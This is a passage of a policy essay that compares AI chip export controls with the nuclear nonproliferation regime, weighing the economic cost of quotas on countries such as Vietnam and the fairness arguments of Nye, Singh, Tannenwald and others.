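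An open model also needs chips to run on. A country that loses hosted access can run open models on its own chips, and one that can't import chips can use hosted models, so losing one is much less harmful than losing both. AI Frontiers argues that if open models are good enough for most business, states will have less reason to stockpile restricted chips. That holds for the best chips, but a few old servers can't run open models for tens of millions of people.

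### Losing the chance to build an industry

A country that uses foreign AI gets the productivity gains but not the profits from selling AI, and it may also learn less. *AI Diffusion to Low-Middle Income Countries* (Andersson Lipcsey, 2024) identifies three ways AI spreads to poorer countries: international supply chains, joint research, and knowledge passed between companies. A rented model can help local firms join a supply chain, but it does less for engineers who want to learn how to train models.

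Most countries can expect to lose little, since few would have produced a leading developer anyway. Harithas objects that forbidding a country to try is very different from telling it that it was never going to win. He reads the rule's stated aim as keeping the quota countries at least a generation behind the frontier. He expects them to respond by building less advanced but independent AI technologies or turning to Chinese open models.

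That reaction would also be costly, because a government that no longer trusts its supplier may spend billions on domestic chips and data centres that do less than the imports they replace. But the loss of national ambition isn't unique to AI. Countries that wanted a complete nuclear industry, with their own enrichment and reprocessing, have made the same complaint for 50 years, and that loss doesn't appear in the price of their electricity either.

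### Comparing the two bills

The table uses the formula to compare the two technologies. For AI's value, it uses 1% and 7% of GDP, the low and high ten-year estimates. It assumes that users who lose local chips but keep hosted access lose 10% of that value, and that users who lose both lose 80%. Nobody has measured those two percentages. For the quota, it uses 70%, the share of demand in Vietnam that the rule could have cut off.

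| Case | Value at stake | Lost with substitute | Demand cut off | Cost, share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying enrichment abroad | 0.6% | 1.4% | 100% | 0.008% |
| No reactors at all | 0.6% | 20% | 100% | 0.12% |
| Chip quota, low estimate | 1% | 10% | 70% | 0.07% |
| Chip quota, high estimate | 7% | 10% | 70% | 0.49% |
| No chips or hosted access, low estimate | 1% | 80% | 100% | 0.8% |
| No chips or hosted access, high estimate | 7% | 80% | 100% | 5.6% |

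The chip quota would have cost Vietnam about eight to sixty times as much as losing what nuclear suppliers usually withhold. This supports the critics, even on Acemoglu's cautious view of AI. Their case is stronger for a country that loses both chips and hosted access, which would cost several percent of GDP on the high estimate. China comes closest to that position, but it has good models and a growing chip industry of its own, so its loss should be well below the figure in the bottom row.

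By the same arithmetic, the quota would have cost Nepal nothing, because Nepal was unlikely to buy enough chips to reach it. On the low estimate, even Vietnam would have lost less from the quota than from a complete refusal of reactors. Productivity statistics are so far closer to the low estimate than the high one, and hosted models keep the loss small wherever people can still use them. Chip controls could therefore be "far more costly" for large economies and for countries cut off from every source of AI, but the 2025 quota would not have been for most of the countries under it.

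## Whether unequal access can be justified

A country can lose a great deal from an export rule without having a just complaint against it. Defenders of the NPT have spent almost 60 years explaining why a treaty may treat states unequally, and their reasons provide a standard for judging chip controls.

### Nye's conditions

Joseph Nye, a Harvard political scientist who helped design President Carter's nonproliferation policy, defended the NPT's inequality in a 1985 *Foreign Policy* article. He set out his conditions for accepting that inequality in a column that the *Taipei Times* (2005) published during that year's NPT review conference.

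Nye conceded that a world without the bomb would have been better. But governments cannot return to that world, because if they all agreed to disarm, some might cheat, and the successful cheaters would most likely be secretive dictatorships. He thought that countries judging impartially, and looking at the consequences, could accept a few states having nuclear weapons if those states met certain conditions:

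- they keep the weapons only for self-defence
- they take special steps to make their use less likely
- they help to preserve the independence of all states, rather than building empires
- they reduce their arsenals as political conditions permit.

In 2005 Nye thought the NPT came close to reflecting these conditions. He also answered the objection that a sovereign state may decide for itself which risks to run. That might be true if only its own people bore the risks, but one country's bomb can lead its neighbours to build their own, as happened with China, India and Pakistan. Each new arsenal also makes accidents and theft more likely. Other countries may therefore refuse to accept the risk.

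Nye's conditions are demanding, and his critics doubt that the nuclear powers meet them. *The Myth of Just Nuclear Deterrence* (Rohlfing, 2023), a reply to Nye's *Nuclear Ethics Revisited* (2023), argues that no government can satisfy his conditions for just deterrence in today's more complex world. *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (Kimball, 2026) argues that none of the five nuclear-weapon states can credibly claim to be complying with Article VI. The last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026, leaving them without agreed limits for the first time since 1972, and no nuclear-armed states are negotiating reductions.

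Nye's last condition leaves room for delay, because he wrote that Article VI requires prompt disarmament only if it would make the world more stable. The nuclear powers judge that for themselves, so the condition does little to constrain them. Their failure to disarm weakens their claim to keep their arsenals, but it does not give other countries a good reason to build more nuclear weapons.

### The charge of "nuclear apartheid"

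India tested five nuclear devices in May 1998. A few months later, Jaswant Singh, a senior adviser to India's prime minister, defended the tests in *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (Singh 1998). The title likened the nuclear order to South Africa's former system of racial rule. Singh asked why nuclear weapons would be dangerous in India's hands if they made five countries safer.

Singh objected to unequal protection as well as unequal possession of nuclear weapons. He said nuclear powers protected the countries from Vancouver to Vladivostok, and the American nuclear umbrella also covered Japan, South Korea and Australasia, which left out only Africa and southern Asia. India had fought a war with China in 1962, China had tested a bomb two years later, and India had sought international guarantees without success. Singh also accused China of violating the NPT by helping Pakistan's weapons programme,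 and said the violation had gone unpunished. He said India would accept either disarmament by everyone or equal security for everyone.

Indian critics of the tests replied in *Himal Southasian* that India was in fact militarily more secure than it had been a decade earlier, because its relations with China, Bangladesh and Sri Lanka had improved. *Himal Southasian* also noted that India had long called nuclear deterrence "abhorrent". Pakistan tested its own devices within three weeks of India's first test, which fits Nye's warning about chain reactions. Singh could answer, however, that Pakistan already had the bomb and had merely revealed it.

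Singh's question is hard for anyone who believes that deterrence works reliably, but easier for Nye, who thought that accidents make every arsenal dangerous. On Nye's view, the existing arsenals give India a good reason to demand disarmament but a poor one for building its own. Bass reaches a similar conclusion in *Just and Unjust Proliferation*, where he finds serious flaws in most arguments for acquiring nuclear weapons and in the arguments many established powers make for keeping them.

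The complaint about unequal protection is stronger. Tannenwald (2013), in *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, counts it among the main grievances of many countries that don't want nuclear weapons. Tannenwald points out that these countries regularly make such complaints, which some American conservatives dismiss as a cynical excuse for seeking the bomb.

Tannenwald argues that states can tolerate unequal rules if the inequality has a principled basis, but not if it only serves the powerful. Defenders of the NPT have found that basis in its members' consent, the benefits members receive in return, the common harm the treaty helps prevent, and independent verification.

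### Consent

Almost every state has joined the NPT, and any member can leave with three months' notice. Some early critics later changed their minds. Dombey, in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, quotes a French note from the 1960s objecting that the draft treaty "sanctions the supremacy of some countries" over the rest. France would have been one of the five privileged states, but it did not join until 1992.

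Consent also gave weaker states some bargaining power. In 1995 Arab governments refused to let the conference extend the treaty indefinitely without a vote until it adopted a resolution, aimed at Israel, calling on every state in the Middle East to join. Each member also benefited from the others' consent. In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Joseph Nye, 1987*, Nye said that a number of states had joined because they wanted their neighbours to stay non-nuclear, with inspectors to check.

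Chip controls lack the consent of the countries they restrict, and they don't assure those countries that their rivals are also showing restraint. American officials wrote the AI Diffusion Rule, which set quotas for about 150 countries, none of which had agreed to them. A quota on Vietnam would not have assured it that China was limiting its own military AI.

Defenders of the controls can reply that a seller needs nobody's consent to refuse a sale. Members of the NPT promised not to make nuclear weapons, whereas an American chip rule leaves other countries free to design and manufacture their own chips. Even Article IV does not compel any particular supplier to sell. If no state is owed another's exports, the United States can refuse to export its chips for any reason.

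The argument that a country may keep its own property is a good one for goods that American companies make at home. But American rules also cover many chips that foreign companies make with American technology, including those from TSMC in Taiwan, and the US government has pressed the Netherlands to withhold the machines that print the most advanced chips. A government that stops other countries from selling, or stops a customer from making its own, is doing more than keeping its property, so it needs a reason that people in other countries could accept.

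### Something in return

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gave non-nuclear-weapon states a claim to peaceful nuclear cooperation and a promise of disarmament. They have seen much more cooperation than disarmament, but because both are in the treaty, they can at least object that the promise of disarmament has been broken.

Suppliers have sometimes accepted the limits they wanted others to observe. In 1977 the Carter administration decided against reprocessing commercial fuel in the United States, despite strong industry pressure to open a partly built plant at Barnwell, South Carolina. Nye recalled that officials thought they could hardly ask others to give up a technology they were using themselves. Japan was still angry, because it needed American permission to run its plant at Tokaimura. The two governments eased the dispute by studying safer ways to operate the plant.

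American chip controls have no counterpart to Article IV. Companies sell hosted access to most of the world, but no government has promised to maintain it, and a single order cut off foreign users' access to Fable 5. Proposals to trade access for restraint would supply such a promise if governments adopted them. The controls also have no counterpart to Barnwell, since American developers keep training larger models while their government restricts other countries' access to chips.

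For the H200, the US government receives payment rather than making it. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that it will take 25% of the revenue from sales to China. A government that considered the chips as dangerous as bombs would be unlikely to license them for a share of the revenue, though the fee does not show that they are harmless.

Some defenders of the NPT think a bargain was never necessary. *Fighting Proliferation* (1996), a collection edited by Sokolski, includes the argument that all states gain from a lower risk of accidental war, or of a war that a smaller power sets off between larger ones. On this view, that gain is enough to justify even discriminatory safeguards. The equivalent defence of chip controls would be that safety from dangerous AI is enough of a benefit to justify them.

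### Preventing a common harm

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make the strongest version of this defence. They argue that AI could help terrorists create biological weapons or attack power and water systems. They also fear that the first state to build superintelligence could gain a "strategic monopoly", leaving even nuclear-armed rivals at its mercy. To keep dangerous AI from terrorist groups and small pariah states, they propose that governments track high-end chips and stop smuggling, much as governments account for fissile material. They also propose that developers guard their models' weights and screen for misuse, as companies that make DNA to order screen for known pathogens.

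An engineered epidemic would spread beyond the countries that make chips. People in Vietnam and Nigeria would be among its victims, so they have their own reasons to want chips kept from anyone likely to start one. Nye's argument about imposed risk applies directly. If the danger of such an epidemic is greater than that of another nuclear arsenal, it can justify a greater burden.

The size of the danger is only part of the calculation, because a control may do little to reduce it. Counting only money, a control is worth its cost if:

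Reduction in the yearly chance of the harm × cost of the harm > yearly cost of the control

Suppose an epidemic would cost $11 trillion, about a tenth of the world's annual income. If the 2025 quota had cost all 150 countries the same share of GDP as Vietnam (0.07% to 0.49%), the total would have been $20 billion to $137 billion a year, given their combined GDP of $28 trillion. To justify that cost, the quota would have had to cut the yearly chance of the epidemic by about 0.2 to 1.2 percentage points. If the harm were ten times as large, a tenth of that reduction would be enough. The actual cost would have been lower, since most of these countries would not have reached their quotas.

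A greater burden therefore does not make unequal access unjust by itself, but it does mean that the restriction needs a greater benefit to justify it. It also matters who bears the burden, since everyone would share the safety while the excluded countries would give up the most for it. Vietnam could agree that the rule was worth having and still object to bearing more of the burden than richer countries that benefit just as much. Its complaint would then be a claim to compensation, and Article IV can be understood as providing such compensation.

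Terrorism is also a poor reason for national quotas. The AI Diffusion Rule let a recipient outside the embargoed countries import about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, far more than a terrorist group would need to run a stolen or published model, so the quotas mainly restricted large national projects. Tracking individual chips, as Hendrycks and colleagues propose, would address the terrorist threat better and burden an honest hospital much less. Their strategy also relies on deterrence, not chip denial, to restrain rival superpowers. They expect countries with more AI chips to outcompete others economically, which supports the critics' view that exclusion has a high economic cost.

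### The price of nonproliferation

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make the opposing case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform economies over decades, as electricity did, and doubt that one breakthrough will give anybody decisive power. They oppose nonproliferation as a general approach to AI because it is hard to enforce. Many people know how to build capable models, and the cost of reaching a given capability keeps falling, so governments would need increasingly intrusive controls to maintain the same restriction.

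Narayanan and Kapoor also think such controls would make society more fragile. If only a few companies could offer advanced AI, a flaw in one company's model could affect everyone who relied on it. They prefer resilience, which means strengthening the systems attackers would target. A model may be unable to detect whether a persuasive email is meant for marketing or fraud, but email providers and web browsers can block fraudulent messages regardless of who wrote them.

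Restriction may also push users towards unsupervised suppliers. Gomes describes a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, before the US Justice Department broke it up. He also cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or had evidence that employees were using forbidden public AI tools. Workplace bans are much easier to evade than export controls, so the survey shows only that demand continues after a ban. Gomes expects fewer users to turn to unsupervised suppliers if a restriction comes with a supervised alternative, such as subsidised access to monitored data centres.

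The events of 2026 support parts of both cases. The sudden loss of Fable 5 is an example of the fragility that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. But the restricted release of Mythos Preview gave defenders several months to build the resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, by repairing software before an open model caught up. The restriction would have achieved much less if those defenders had also been refused access.

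### Independent verification

The claim that denying access prevents harm is more persuasive if someone other than the supplier can check it. IAEA inspectors report to an agency with some 180 member states, and a government they suspect can respond before the agency's board. Inspection also helps honest customers, who can use it to show that their reactors are peaceful and so keep their supplies.

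Nuclear inspection is also unequal. Non-nuclear-weapon states must open all their nuclear material to inspection, while the five nuclear powers volunteer a small fraction of their facilities. Tannenwald contrasts this with the treaties on chemical and biological weapons, which place the same obligations on every party. Even so, the inspectors do not work for the country that wants to stop a sale.

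The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the American export rules for chips, judges the applications and decides whether a buyer has broken its promises. The laboratories that test H200s are independent of the exporter, but they are American and check only the hardware. The AI Diffusion Rule let governments double their quotas by giving Washington certain assurances, but they had no outside body to appeal to if Washington refused.

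Sharing evidence can partly make up for the lack of an inspector. In 1977 the United States wanted France to cancel the sale of a reprocessing plant to Pakistan, but France insisted the plant was for civilian use. Nye showed a French official intelligence about Pakistan's weapons plans, edited to protect its sources. He remembered the official replying that France would have to change its position if the information was true, and he credited the evidence, rather than American pressure, for the change. By contrast, the government's letter ordering the withdrawal of Fable 5 gave no details that Anthropic or foreign users could dispute.

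### Amodei and Huang

The best-known exchange about chips and bombs gave the public little evidence of that kind. In an interview with Bloomberg at Davos on 20 January 2026, Amodei compared selling chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. He added that it was like making that sale and then boasting that Boeing had made the casings, according to eWeek's *Davos 2026* (2026). He based the comparison on what the chips might soon run. The American Bazaar reports that he asked people to imagine 100 million people smarter than any Nobel Prize winner, in a data centre under one country's control.

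AI systems that capable could both cure diseases and design missiles. Amodei's comparison of chip sales to nuclear weapons sales therefore assumes that civilian and military uses can hardly be separated, and it treats the chip as if it were already the weapon. Taken literally, the comparison covers too much. The NPT forbids the transfer of nuclear weapons to anyone, including close allies, while Amodei was objecting to one buyer, and his own company runs its models on the same kind of hardware.

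Tom's Hardware reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told students at Stanford that the comparison made no sense. He replied that a billion people own Nvidia GPUs, treating the chips as ordinary goods with incidental military uses. But most of those people bought graphics cards for games, and the dispute is about data-centre chips.

Huang gave a better argument in his interview with Patel. He said that Anthropic had trained Mythos on a "fairly mundane" amount of computing of a type abundant in China, and that research dialogue with China was probably the safest course (NDTV). If he is right, withholding more chips would do little to stop China from training a similar model, but it would also harm China less than critics of the controls suggest. His argument also undermines his comparison with household goods, because it implies that ordinary commercial chips can be used to train a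 model capable of attacking critical software.

Both companies had money at stake. Nvidia announced a $4.5 billion charge in May 2025 after new American rules stopped it selling its H20 chips in China, according to Fortune (2025). Huang later suggested that some companies hoped for regulations "to their advantage", though he named none (Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026)). Anthropic would gain if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips. But Amodei was also criticising a supplier and a major investor, as Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026) notes. In November 2025, Nvidia and Microsoft announced plans to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic. Risking that relationship makes it more likely that Amodei believed what he said, but it doesn't make the comparison more accurate.

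### Rivals and third countries

Even if Amodei's argument succeeds, it applies only to rivals. States have long refused to arm their rivals, and they don't need a treaty to justify it. A government that expects to face Chinese AI in a war can withhold chips in self-defence, which would satisfy Nye's first condition. It is harder to defend a measure that mainly protects a commercial lead, such as the rule limiting China's H200 shipments to half of American sales.

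Self-defence can also provoke the danger it is meant to avoid. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a state afraid of falling permanently behind may attack its rival's data centres first, and note that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. According to Hatz's review, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both stood to gain from stopping the spread of weapons. The United States and China have no such understanding about AI. Until they do, denying chips to China is a move in their rivalry, and it does not have the legitimacy of a treaty that both sides of the Cold War supported.

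Rationing chips to India, Vietnam or Poland needs a different defence, because these countries do not threaten the United States. Officials worry mainly that chips sent there will be diverted to China. Smuggling makes that worry reasonable, but a quota restricts every customer in a country because of what a few dealers might do. If the United States can track chips or screen buyers instead, it should have to explain why those measures would not be enough.

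Third countries also notice how suppliers treat their peers. South Korea asked the United States for permission to enrich uranium and reprocess fuel, and by Tannenwald's account its leaders found it deeply unfair that Japan, another close American ally, could do both. Poland could make the same complaint about Norway's better access under the AI Diffusion Rule. A difference in treatment is easier to defend if it depends on something a country can change, such as weak customs enforcement. Emery-Xu and colleagues, whose work Hatz also reviews, warn that clubs of technologically advanced states risk dividing countries into permanent ranks.

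### Temporary and permanent denial

Many states accepted the nuclear inequality because they expected it to end. The scholar William Walker, quoted in Foreign Policy In Focus, describes the five powers' possession of nuclear weapons as "a temporary trust", with disarmament as the lasting goal. The NPT was originally to run for 25 years. When its members extended it indefinitely in 1995, Singh saw the inequality becoming permanent. Tannenwald similarly criticises how a system for moving towards a disarmed world has turned into one for managing the existing arsenals.

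Chip controls look more temporary. The AI Diffusion Rule set quotas only up to 2027, and BIS never enforced them. Falling prices also shorten the wait for any particular capability. But a rule that always allows the previous generation of chips keeps its targets a generation behind for as long as it lasts, even though it eventually allows them each chip.

Being a generation behind is tolerable for most civilian uses. It would be far more serious if Hendrycks and colleagues are right that the first country to build superintelligence could dominate the rest, because a one-year lead might then last indefinitely. That possibility is the United States' strongest reason to deny chips to China, and an equally strong reason for China not to accept being denied them.

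A delay in access is easiest to justify when it depends on a task that can be finished. Defenders with early access to Mythos Preview had software to repair, and each repair made wider release safer. A government could set similar conditions for access to chips by naming the safeguards a country must adopt and letting an outside body judge when it has done so. Article VI of the NPT, by contrast, sets no deadline for disarmament and appoints no body to judge compliance, and the non-nuclear-weapon states have been waiting since 1970.
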